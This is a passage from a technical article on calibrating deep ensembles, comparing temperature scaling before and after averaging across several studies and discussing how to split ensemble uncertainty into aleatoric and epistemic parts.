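Rahaman and Thiery found that fitting T on the training set, which would leave all the labelled data available for training, didn't improve calibration. They also tried fitting on altered training images, including blends of two images with labels blended to match, but the results weren't satisfactory. Large networks classify nearly all of the unaltered training examples correctly, so the condition at the minimum is met at a T that is far too low for new inputs.

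Guo and colleagues point out that the calibration set can be the validation set, the held-out data already used to choose settings such as the learning rate. Heiss and colleagues reuse their validation set this way and report results on separate test data. The calibration examples should resemble the inputs the ensemble will receive in use, because a temperature fitted on clear photographs may be wrong for blurred ones.

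For an ensemble, the calibration examples must also be new to every member, because p̄ will tend to look better on an example that even one member has trained on than on a new input. Members that each hold out a different part of the data therefore have no common calibration set. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested a compromise in which each member shares half of its held-out examples with one neighbour and half with another. Every example then helps to train some of the members, but only pairs of members can be tested on data that neither has seen. The compromise helped most when they held out a lot of data. On NCI1, a set of 4,110 labelled graphs, holding out half of the training data this way gave an NLL of 0.432, compared with 0.478 when all members held out the same half.

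### How many examples to hold out

Fitting T takes far less data than training a network because T is a single number. In the first hand-worked fit, if the true accuracy is 80%, a calibration set of 50 examples will contain between 37 and 43 correct predictions about three times in four, which puts the fitted T between 0.47 and 0.81. With 500 examples, the range is 0.56 to 0.67. Even 50 examples are enough to show that this ensemble needs sharpening.

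Rahaman and Thiery's experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used 50 of their 1,000 labelled images for calibration and repeated the fit with 100 different calibration sets. The ECE on the test images varied considerably, with a mean of 0.033 and a standard deviation of 0.019, but the unscaled ensemble's ECE was much higher, at 0.139. On CIFAR-100, with 300 calibration images, the ECE averaged 0.021 and varied by only about 0.005.

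Fifty examples aren't always enough to fit the temperature. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of the 50,000 available images they held out. They applied one shared temperature to the members before averaging. In a separate comparison, the best temperature was nearly identical for pool-then-calibrate, so the results should mostly carry over.

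| Held out | Images | Error rate | NLL before scaling | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.11% | 0.129 | 0.544 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 4.12% | 0.130 | 1.052 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 4.08% | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 1% | 500 | 4.09% | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 4.13% | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 4.26% | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4.35% | 0.136 | 0.135 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 4.66% | 0.145 | 0.144 |

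With 50 or 100 images, scaling made the NLL several times worse on average. The ten runs varied so much that a few very bad fits probably account for most of the increase. A likely cause of these fits is a calibration set with few or no mistakes. At an error rate of about 4%, a random set of 50 images has roughly a one in eight chance of containing no mistakes. Rahaman and Thiery's ensemble was wrong on about 30% of the test images, so a calibration set of 50 would have contained about 15 mistakes. Accurate ensembles may therefore need larger calibration sets than inaccurate ones.

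The lower rows show that holding out too much data hurts performance. As the held-out share grows from 1% to 20%, the error rate rises from 4.09% to 4.66% because the networks have fewer images to learn from, and the NLL rises from 0.129 to 0.144. A better temperature can't make up for this, since scaling never lowered the NLL by more than about 0.001 in these runs. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out 1 to 5% of the data, using the same examples for every member, usually worked best across their four datasets of images, graphs, tables and text.

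Whether even 5% is worth holding out depends on how badly calibrated the ensemble is. For the CIFAR-10 ensembles in the table, which were already close to calibrated, holding out 5% raised NLL more than scaling lowered it. For Rahaman and Thiery, holding out the same share was worthwhile. Their ensemble trained on 950 images was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 70.7% for one trained on all 1,000, but its NLL after scaling was 0.910 instead of 0.961.

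## Why the averaging comes before the scaling

Pool-then-calibrate fits the temperature after averaging because averaging changes the confidence of the predictions. Temperature scaling works well on single networks, but averaging members that are each calibrated on their own usually produces an underconfident ensemble. A temperature can correct this only if the user fits it to the ensemble's own score.

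### How averaging lowers confidence

Take the class that p̄ ranks first. No member can give that class a higher probability than it gives its own top class, so

max_k p̄_k ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_m,k.

The averaged prediction is never more confident than its members are on average. The two confidences are equal when all members favour the same class, and the averaged prediction is less confident if any member favours a different one. Suppose two members give cat 0.8 and 0.6, and a third gives cat 0.2 and dog 0.6. The members' mean confidence is 0.667, but the average gives cat only 0.533.

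The averaged prediction p̄ has higher entropy than the members' mean entropy, even when the members agree on the top class. In the three-member example, where cat had the highest or joint-highest probability in every member, the members' entropies are 0.639, 0.898 and 1.055. Their mean is 0.864, and the entropy of p̄ is 0.928. Rahaman and Thiery point out that this always happens when members differ, because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities.

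Averaging can lower confidence, which helps if the members were overconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) uses accuracy to show when the drop goes too far. Suppose that each member's average confidence over a test set equals its accuracy, and that the same is true of the ensemble. Since the ensemble's average confidence can't exceed the members' mean confidence, its accuracy can't exceed their mean accuracy. So calibrated members can form a calibrated average only if the ensemble is no more accurate than its members are on average. People build ensembles because they usually are more accurate, and in that case the average of calibrated members is underconfident.

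Averaging spoils the match between confidence and accuracy, but Wu and Gales also show that it preserves a weaker property. If every member's probability for cat, averaged over all inputs, matches the share of cats, then p̄'s does too.

### An identity for two classes

Rahaman and Thiery measure the effect exactly for tasks with two classes. Let p be the predicted probability of the first class, and let y be 1 if that class is the true one and 0 otherwise. Their deviation-from-calibration score is

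DC(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)],

where E is the average over inputs. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second is what the squared error would be on average if the labels were drawn with probability p. A positive score means that the errors are larger than the stated probabilities imply, which is overconfidence, and a negative score means underconfidence.

Because y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the expression inside the brackets simplifies:

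(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = y − p − 2py + 2p² = (2p − 1)(p − y).

If a classifier is calibrated, the average of y over the inputs that receive the prediction p is p, so the score is zero. A score of zero doesn't guarantee calibration, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

Now replace p by the average of M members. Every term in y − p − 2py + 2p² except the last is linear in p, so averaging the members' predictions also averages those terms. Only the square behaves differently:

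DC(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m DC(p_m) − 2 E[(1/M) Σ_m p_m² − p̄²].

The expression in the last bracket is the variance of the members' predictions on one input. Twice that variance equals the mean squared difference over all M² ordered pairs of members, which gives the identity in the form that Rahaman and Thiery state, here with equal weights:

DC(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m DC(p_m) − (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j E[(p_i − p_j)²].

If every member is calibrated, the first sum is zero and the score of the average is negative unless all members make the same predictions. The more their predictions differ, the more underconfident the average becomes.

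If the members are overconfident, the result depends on how the two terms compare. With a mean member score of +0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1 among the members' predictions on a typical input, the average scores +0.05 − 2 × 0.01 = +0.03 and is still overconfident. At a standard deviation of about 0.16 the two terms cancel, and at 0.2 the average scores −0.03. Rahaman and Thiery think this is why early studies credited ensembles with improving calibration. The members in those studies were mildly overconfident, so averaging reduced the overconfidence.

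The same algebra works for more than two classes if we sum the squared error over all of them. Calibration must then hold in the strict sense, for the whole vector of probabilities.

Before deep ensembles existed, Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. They proposed pooling the forecasts and then recalibrating the result with a flexible curve taken from the beta distribution. Pool-then-calibrate follows the same order but uses a temperature instead of that curve.

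### Two forecasters with independent clues

A small example shows why the average is underconfident. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters each read their own instrument. Each instrument is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather, and their errors are independent. Each forecaster puts the probability of rain at 0.8 when her instrument indicates rain and at 0.2 when it doesn't. Both are perfectly calibrated.

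When two separate instruments both give a 0.8 probability of rain, the chance of rain is higher than 0.8 because each reading is separate evidence for it. Each reading multiplies the odds of rain by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so odds that start at 1 end at 16, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.941.

| Forecasts of rain | Share of days | True chance of rain | Average | Average at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
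| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.941 | 0.8 | 0.941 |
| 0.8 and 0.2, in either order | 32% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.059 | 0.2 | 0.059 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the averaged probabilities before renormalising, so 0.8 becomes 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.941. The NLL is 0.500 for either forecaster alone, 0.429 for the average and 0.374 for the average at T = 0.5, which is the lowest possible with these two instruments.

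The identity gives the right deficit here. The forecasters differ by 0.6 on 32% of the days, so the variance is 0.09 on those days and zero on the rest. The average should score −2 × 0.32 × 0.09 = −0.058. A direct calculation from the days when they agree gives 0.68 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.941), which is also −0.058.

The correction is exact only because the example is so simple. With three such forecasters, unanimous days need a temperature of 0.33 and two-to-one days need 0.29, so no single T is exact for both. And if the two forecasters in the original example read the same instrument, the second 0.8 adds no information, the average of 0.8 is correct, and the best T is 1. The members of a deep ensemble fall somewhere between these cases. They learn from the same examples but make partly different mistakes, and nobody can work out in advance how much their predictions overlap, so T has to be estimated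 from data.

### Four procedures

Rahaman and Thiery compare four ways of turning M members into one prediction.

| Procedure | Prediction | Temperatures | Chosen to minimise | Can it change the top class of p̄? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | p̄ | none | – | no |
| Separate member temperatures | (1/M) Σ_m softmax(log p_m / T_m) | M | each member's own NLL | yes |
| Shared member temperature | (1/M) Σ_m softmax(log p_m / T) | 1 | the NLL of the average | yes |
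| Pool-then-calibrate | softmax(log p̄ / T) | 1 | the NLL of the scaled average | no |

Separate member temperatures leave the two forecasters' average at 0.8, because each forecaster is already calibrated and her best temperature is 1. A shared member temperature of 0.5 moves each forecaster from 0.8 to 0.941, so when they agree, the average is also 0.941. That average is correct, but each forecaster alone is now badly overconfident, since she is still right only 80% of the time.

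A shared member temperature therefore succeeds even though it scales before averaging. Choosing T by the ensemble's score rather than its members' scores matters most. The remaining differences between a shared member temperature and pool-then-calibrate are practical.

Scaling each member before averaging can change which class wins. Suppose three members choosing between cat and dog give cat probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.30. The average is 0.517, so cat wins. Scaling each member at T = 0.5 first changes the probabilities to 0.997, 0.155 and 0.155. The average falls to 0.436, so dog wins. The first probability was already close to 1, so it rose by only 0.047, while the other two each fell by 0.145.

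Pool-then-calibrate is also slightly easier to fit, because with a shared member temperature the user must rescale and average all M predictions again for every T she tries. The NLL is also no longer guaranteed to be convex in β under a shared member temperature, because a sum of several softmax curves can bend upward or downward. However, scaling the members first lets a user inspect each scaled member separately, which is the reason Fredsgaard and Schmidt give for preferring it.

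#### The geometric pool

The order makes no difference for the geometric pool with one temperature, as mentioned earlier, and the proof is short. Scaling member m turns its log-probability for class k into log p_m,k / T − c_m, where c_m is a normalising constant that is the same for every class. Averaging over members gives

(1/T) × (1/M) Σ_m log p_m,k − (1/M) Σ_m c_m.

The last term doesn't depend on k, so the softmax cancels it. This leaves the average of the log-probabilities, divided by T, just as if one had pooled first. The proof requires all members to share a single T. With separate temperatures, member m's log-probabilities get a weight of 1/T_m, which gives a weighted geometric pool.

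The geometric pool can also correct a wider class of forecasters than the linear pool can. At T = 1/M it multiplies the members' odds, so if rain and no rain start out equally likely, independent forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to the correct 0.931. The linear pool at the same temperature, T = 0.5, gives 0.900. This example doesn't justify the geometric pool in general, because ensemble members' clues aren't independent.

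### Small training sets

Rahaman and Thiery tested the four procedures on ensembles of 30 networks. They used the small versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs (Imagenette and Imagewoof), and 5,000 retinal scans showing diabetic eye disease. They kept the training data fixed and repeated each fit with 50 different calibration sets, so the variation they report comes from the choice of calibration examples, not retraining.

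The researchers trained the networks with mixup, which blends random pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup helps when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10 it raised the accuracy of a single network from 63.7% to 66.5% and cut its ECE from 0.207 to 0.070. But strong mixup tends to leave networks underconfident, and averaging their probabilities then makes the underconfidence worse.

The table gives results for CIFAR-100, Imagenette, the retinal scans and a set of handwritten digits, MNIST.

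| Dataset | Labelled images | ECE, one member | ECE, plain average | ECE, pool-then-calibrate | NLL, one member | NLL, plain average | NLL, pool-then-calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.054 | 0.178 | 0.021 | 2.180 | 1.911 | 1.787 |
| Imagenette | 1,000 | 0.145 | 0.182 | 0.035 | 0.796 | 0.753 | 0.638 |
| Retinal scans | 5,000 | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.657 | 0.641 | 0.637 |
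| MNIST | 500 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.021 | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.306 |

Plain averaging lowered the NLL and raised the ECE every time. The ensemble would have looked worse than one of its members to anyone who checked only the ECE. A single temperature then lowered the ECE and reduced the NLL further. The temperature accounted for a good part of the total improvement in NLL on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, but very little of it on the retinal scans.

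Across the datasets and measures tested, giving each member its own temperature did worse than either method that fits one temperature to the ensemble's score, and those two methods performed about equally well. The reliability curves show that with separate temperatures, each member was close to calibrated but their average was underconfident. A shared temperature made the members slightly overconfident and left the average nearly calibrated, the same pattern as with the two forecasters.

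The fitted temperature was below 1 in all of their experiments, so every one of these averages needed sharpening.

#### Ensemble size

Thirty networks are more than most people train, but the loss of confidence sets in much earlier. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images:

| Members | ECE, plain average | ECE, pool-then-calibrate | Brier score, plain average | Brier score, pool-then-calibrate |
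|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | – | 0.464 | – |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.034 | 0.440 | 0.415 |
| 8 | 0.134 | 0.030 | 0.435 | 0.410 |
| 15 | 0.139 | 0.032 | 0.432 | 0.406 |

Four members with a temperature had a better Brier score than fifteen without one, at about a quarter of the computation.

The identity may explain why the ECE of the plain average levels off. If members are random draws from the same training procedure, the expected variance among M of them is (M − 1)/M of its limit, or 75% at four members, 88% at eight and 93% at fifteen. At those sizes, the ECE exceeded a single member's by 0.051, 0.061 and 0.066, or 72%, 88% and 94% of 0.07. The ECE isn't the DC score, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the close match may be partly luck.

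The effect also occurs with members that weren't trained from separate random starts. Rahaman and Thiery averaged 20 predictions from SWAG, which samples networks from around the end of one training run, and from Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network at each prediction. With mixup and the full training sets, averaging raised the ECE in all four tests, with the largest increase, from 0.049 to 0.091, for dropout on CIFAR-100.

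#### Noisy images

They then tested an ensemble trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on images with added random noise. Accuracy was 59.4% for the members and 64.6% for the ensemble. The ECE was 0.066 for the members, 0.151 for the plain average and 0.017 for pool-then-calibrate. The NLL was 1.237, 1.145 and 1.059, in the same order. The correction therefore still worked when the inputs changed. But they tested only one type of noise, and the plain average was so underconfident that almost any reasonable sharpening would have helped.

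### The full CIFAR-100 training set

Small training sets and heavy mixup favour pool-then-calibrate because both leave a lot of underconfidence to remove. Rahaman and Thiery also ran a more ordinary test with all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images and no mixup.

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members, unscaled | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
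| Members, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Here the unscaled members were overconfident, and averaging their probabilities improved the ECE. Giving each member its own temperature before averaging made the members much better, but it made the ensemble worse than one with no calibration on every measure except accuracy.

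Much of this follows from the fact that the averaged prediction can't be more confident than its members are on average. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall average confidence and accuracy. The scaled members had an accuracy of 70.8% and an ECE of 0.021, so their average confidence was at most about 72.9%. Their averaged prediction can't have been more confident than that, yet it was right 78.4% of the time, so its ECE had to be at least 0.055. The actual ECE was more than twice that, presumably because the members often favoured different classes.

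Pool-then-calibrate gave the best NLL and Brier score, but they were only slightly better than the plain average's. Averaging lowered the NLL by about 0.39, and applying the temperature lowered it by another 0.012. The individually scaled members had a lower ECE than pool-then-calibrate, 0.021 against 0.034, but a far worse NLL. The table has no row for a shared member temperature, so it doesn't separate the effect of averaging first from the effect of fitting T to the ensemble's score.

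### Other tests of the order

#### Temperatures fitted to the ECE

Wu and Gales ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 with 45,000 training images, 5,000 calibration images and four network designs. They either scaled each member with its own temperature before averaging or scaled the average afterwards. They chose the temperatures to minimise the ECE, which makes their NLL results hard to interpret.

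| Network | ECE, unscaled | ECE, members scaled | ECE, average scaled | NLL, unscaled | NLL, members scaled | NLL, average scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 1.974 | 1.964 | 1.929 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.670 | 0.691 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.632 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.623 | 0.613 | 0.612 |

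Scaling the average gave an equal or lower ECE for every design, but LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, was the only one for which the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs. For DenseNet-100, both kinds of scaling improved the ECE and worsened the NLL.

Each round of averaging needs its own correction, even when every input is already calibrated. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that pooled twice. The ensemble of each design was averaged and then calibrated with its own temperature, and the four calibrated ensembles were combined in a weighted average. The result was slightly underconfident again, with an ECE of 0.022.Vpplying one more temperature reduced the ECE to 0.012 and the NLL from 0.577 to 0.570.

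#### A slight advantage for scaling first

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, studied how an ensemble's NLL falls as it grows. They compared applying a single temperature before and after averaging. The two orders performed similarly, though scaling first was slightly better in most cases. They also report that Ashukha and colleagues had already applied a temperature to averaged predictions in a paper on evaluating ensembles. So the procedure was in use before Rahaman and Thiery named it and studied the order for its own sake.

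Lobacheva and colleagues chose to scale first for a different reason. Suppose the temperature is fixed, and the probability that a randomly trained member gives to the true class of some input has mean μ and variance σ² after scaling. The expected NLL of an average of M members on that input is then approximately

−log μ + σ² / (2μ²M),

so adding members always helps. With the temperature applied after averaging, they found cases in which the NLL at a fixed temperature rose as the ensemble grew. A likely reason is that averaging more members removes more confidence, which makes the old temperature too high. Anyone using pool-then-calibrate should therefore refit T after adding or removing members.

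They also found that the best temperature could be above or below 1, depending on the dataset and the network, and that it rose with network size. Even large ensembles can therefore remain overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery always found temperatures below 1 because of their training conditions, so their result doesn't apply to all ensembles.

#### Four tasks in 2025

Fredsgaard and Schmidt extended the comparison beyond images. Besides CIFAR-10 they used NCI1 (the set of labelled graphs), Covertype (a table of land measurements for predicting the type of forest) and AG News (news articles in four categories). The ensembles had four members for CIFAR-10 and NCI1 and eight for the others. These are the results with 5% of the data held out for calibration:

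| Task | NLL, no scaling | NLL, separate | NLL, shared | ECE, no scaling | ECE, separate | ECE, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| NCI1 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Covertype | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AG News | 0.235 | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

The results support the argument against giving each member its own temperature, most clearly on AG News. Separate temperatures there cut the average member's ECE from 0.038 to 0.016 but doubled the ensemble's from 0.021 to 0.042. On Covertype, they didn't harm the ensemble's calibration. The members there probably differed too little for averaging to lower confidence much, since the ensemble's error rate was 3.35%, close to a typical member's 3.49%.

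The case for scaling at all is much weaker here. A shared temperature lowered the NLL by 0.001 on two tasks, left it unchanged on one and raised it slightly on NCI1. The reported ECE on AG News is the same before and after scaling at this setting, although Fredsgaard and Schmidt count that task among those where shared scaling improved calibration.

On NCI1, the shared temperature worsened the ECE from 0.028 to 0.039. The calibration set held only about 164 graphs, and the plain average was already fairly well calibrated, so errors in the fitted temperature could easily outweigh any benefit. With half of the training data held out, the shared temperature improved the plain average's ECE from 0.086 to 0.041 and its NLL from 0.559 to 0.478.

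In a direct comparison on all four tasks, the shared member temperature and pool-then-calibrate had nearly identical best temperatures, NLL and ECE. Only the shared temperature changed the error rate, and the change was small. The comparison used a single random seed, but its results agree with the two studies from 2020. These experiments give no strong reason to choose one method over the other on performance.

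#### Early stopping as a substitute

Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found a way to get much of the same benefit during training. Early stopping ends training when the NLL on held-out data stops improving. People usually apply it to each network separately, but they can instead stop all members together when the ensemble's NLL stops improving. The members then train for longer. Their own NLL and calibration generally get worse, while the ensemble's NLL and error rate improve. Like a shared temperature below 1, the longer training makes the members overconfident enough for their average to be about right.

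Fitting a temperature after this kind of training gave no significant further gain. The NLL went from 0.473 to 0.476 on NCI1, from 0.241 to 0.239 on AG News and from 0.223 to 0.213 on CIFAR-10, and it didn't change on Covertype. The CIFAR-10 change is the largest, but with only five runs, chance could explain it.

#### Language models

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reported how much recalibration could improve the predictions of language models, which assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. They trained small models that predict text one byte at a time, formed geometric pools of two or three models, and fitted one temperature to each pool on half of the held-out text. They scored each pool with its temperature on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Across 24 combinations of model size and training length, the temperature lowered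 the loss by 0.07 to 0.47 thousandths of a bit per byte. The total loss was between about 1 and 2 bits per byte, so the gain was well under a thousandth of the total.

They also fitted a correction with over 130,000 adjustable numbers. It gained up to 9 thousandths of a bit on the smallest models but less than half a thousandth on the largest. A gain that small means that a single temperature could have corrected almost nothing. As they note, it doesn't prove that little miscalibration remains, because a different correction might remove more.

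These pools had few members, and the models had learned to predict the same kind of text they were tested on. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested 45 public models individually, and applying a temperature helped just as little. This result may not hold for language models used as classifiers. The content-moderation models in *Safety-Flag*, for instance, needed temperatures of 2.7 or more.

### When the step helps

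How much a temperature helps after averaging depends on how far the members' overconfidence and disagreement are from cancelling out. It helps most when the members are already calibrated or underconfident and disagree a lot, as with scarce data and mixup. On CIFAR-100 with 5,000 images, the temperature lowered the NLL by 0.124, ten times as much as with the full training set and no mixup. It can also help when the members are so overconfident that their average is still overconfident. When the two effects roughly cancel, or the members are nearly calibrated and nearly identical, the temperature helps little and may do harm if it is fitted on a small calibration set.

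A user can tell which case applies by comparing the plain average's confidence with its accuracy on held-out data. If the two match in most confidence bins, leaving T at 1 is reasonable. If she fits a temperature, she should choose the one that minimizes the ensemble's NLL, whether she applies it before or after averaging.

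## Two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble

A classifier may give the label "cat" a probability of 0.7 because the photograph is so blurred that only 70% of photographs like it show cats, or because it has seen too few similar photographs to learn the right probability. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. An ensemble seems to offer a way to tell them apart, because its members may all give 0.7, which would suggest aleatoric uncertainty, or may disagree but average 0.7, which would suggest epistemic uncertainty.

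### What the true probabilities would settle

Heiss and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for an observer who knew the true class probabilities for every input, but not which class any particular input belongs to. They define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes from not knowing those probabilities. The toss of a fair coin has aleatoric uncertainty, because even the observer couldn't predict the result. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and we don't know which, we would also give heads a probability of 0.5, but our uncertainty would be epistemic, because the observer would know the result.

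Many papers instead define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose every training example comes from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips. The classifier has to predict labels at a second place, where every label is the same but the classifier doesn't know which one. The observer would have no uncertainty about the labels at the second place, so all of the classifier's uncertainty there is epistemic. A single label from the second place would remove that uncertainty, but more examples from the first place would never reduce it.

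Recording more features can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Suppose half of the houses with a given price and area sell in time, so the entropy is 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If 90% of them sell in one part of town and 10% in the other, recording the location lowers the observer's entropy to 0.325 nats. This is consistent with the definition because true probabilities are always conditional on the recorded features, so adding location changes which probabilities the observer is asked for.

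An extra feature can't raise aleatoric uncertainty on average, but it can for some inputs. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-square-foot apartment listed at $10 million. It almost certainly won't sell, but if we learn that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, its chance of selling rises to about a half. Suppose 2% of such listings are Park Avenue penthouses, half of which sell, and none of the other listings sell. Adding location as a feature raises the entropy from 0.056 to 0.693 for the penthouses and lowers it to zero for the rest, so the average falls to 0.014.

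Taken far enough, this reasoning could remove aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues make a similar point about dice in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023). This causes little trouble for calibration because the features are fixed before anyone fits a temperature.

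A model family that is too simple for the data is a harder case. Suppose a crop fails 90% of the time in the driest and wettest quarters of fields, and 10% of the time in the rest. A model whose log-odds must be linear in soil moisture can't represent this pattern. If moisture is evenly spread, the model's best fit is a failure probability of 0.5 everywhere, with an entropy of 0.693. The observer's entropy is 0.325, so the remaining 0.368 is epistemic.

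Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe two schools that disagree about how to classify such an error. One counts it as aleatoric, since no amount of data removes it while the model stays linear. The other counts it as epistemic, since a more flexible model would remove it. Heiss and colleagues reply that the conflict disappears once the models are expressive enough, because a large neural network can approximate almost any function. Their reply resolves the crop example, but expressive networks can still share errors for other reasons.

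### Splitting the entropy of the average

The usual measure comes from Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. They worked with Bayesian networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single set of weights. For an ensemble, an average over the M members takes the place of that distribution:

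H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄).

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which represents total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' mean entropy, read as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the members' mean Kullback–Leibler divergence from the averaged prediction, read as epistemic uncertainty. This second term is the usual measure of disagreement among members.

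The equation is exact for any set of members. Each divergence is Σ_k p_m,k log p_m,k − Σ_k p_m,k log p̄_k. Averaged over members, the first sum is minus the mean entropy. Averaging replaces p_m,k with p̄_k in the second term, which, including its minus sign, becomes the entropy of p̄.

Suppose an ensemble of two members classifies two inputs, each into one of two classes. The table gives each member's probability for the first class, along with the entropies in nats.

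| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Input E | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.443 | 0.168 |

On input A the members agree that the outcome is noisy. On input E one member is nearly certain of the first class and the other slightly favours the second. The members' entropies on E are 0.199 and 0.688, which average 0.443. If exactly one of the members had the true probabilities, finding out which would lower our entropy on E by 0.168 on average. Finding out would make no difference on A. Heiss and colleagues compare situations like A to doctors who all find a case too uncertain to diagnose, and situations like E to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

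Disagreement is also the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much we expect to learn from a label about which member is right. Depeweg and colleagues used this to decide which inputs to label next. Labels are more useful for disputed inputs, where they can rule out some of the candidate weights, than for inputs that are merely noisy. They compared selection by disagreement with selection by total entropy on three simulated problems, all of which involved predicting numbers rather than classes. After 150 rounds, the test log-likelihoods (higher is better) were −1.79 for disagreement and −1.92 for total entropy on the first problem, −2.04 and −2.06 on the second, and 1.18 and 0.57 on the third. Disagreement was clearly better on the first and third problems and about equal on the second, where the two scores behaved similarly.

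### Conflict and ignorance

Disagreement between ensemble members can be useful for choosing labels even if it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it measures conflict between members, not ignorance.

With two classes, disagreement reaches its maximum of 0.693 when half of the members give the first class a probability of 0 and the other half give it 1. It is only 0.193 when the members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues think the even spread should score highest, because it is a common way to represent knowing nothing, while members at the two extremes at least imply that the label isn't noisy.

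They also object that disagreement depends on the members' probabilities themselves as well as the distance between them. Input E's members are 0.5 apart and have a disagreement of 0.168. Moving them to 0.75 and 0.25 keeps them 0.5 apart but lowers the disagreement to 0.131, even though the average is now 0.5 and the prediction looks less certain.

Heiss and colleagues accept the arithmetic but question what the extreme case means in practice. Many common networks have logits that keep growing roughly linearly as an input moves away from the training data, so their probabilities drift towards 0 or 1. Members at opposite extremes are then a sign that the input is unfamiliar, not evidence that its label is free of noise. They suggest treating any disagreement above that of the even spread as high and giving little weight to differences beyond that point. Input E, at 0.168, would fall just below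 this threshold.

This is a reasonable defence of using disagreement as a warning sign, but not as a scale, since the same advice is to ignore roughly the upper 70% of the range.

Kirchhof and colleagues use the two-extremes case to show how much definitions of epistemic uncertainty differ. Researchers who equate it with disagreement consider it maximal there. Those who count the plausible models left consider it close to zero, because only two remain. A third group looks at how much training data lies near the input, so they can't determine epistemic uncertainty from the members' predictions alone. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two-way division doesn't suit chatbots, which can reduce seemingly irreducible uncertainty by asking a question. A classifier with a fixed input can't do that, so this argument applies less here.

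#### The other half of the split

The members' mean entropy is also an unreliable measure of noise. It averages the members' estimates of how noisy an input is, and Wimmer and colleagues point out that members with inaccurate probabilities can't reliably estimate the noise either. The average can be higher or lower than the true noise.

Their experiments show the effect. They trained both ensembles of ten networks and a method that draws ten samples around one trained network, using growing shares of two image datasets. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in the data didn't change. They also shrank the images, down to about three pixels by three. The ensembles' mean entropy rose, as it should, but disagreement stayed very low even as accuracy collapsed.

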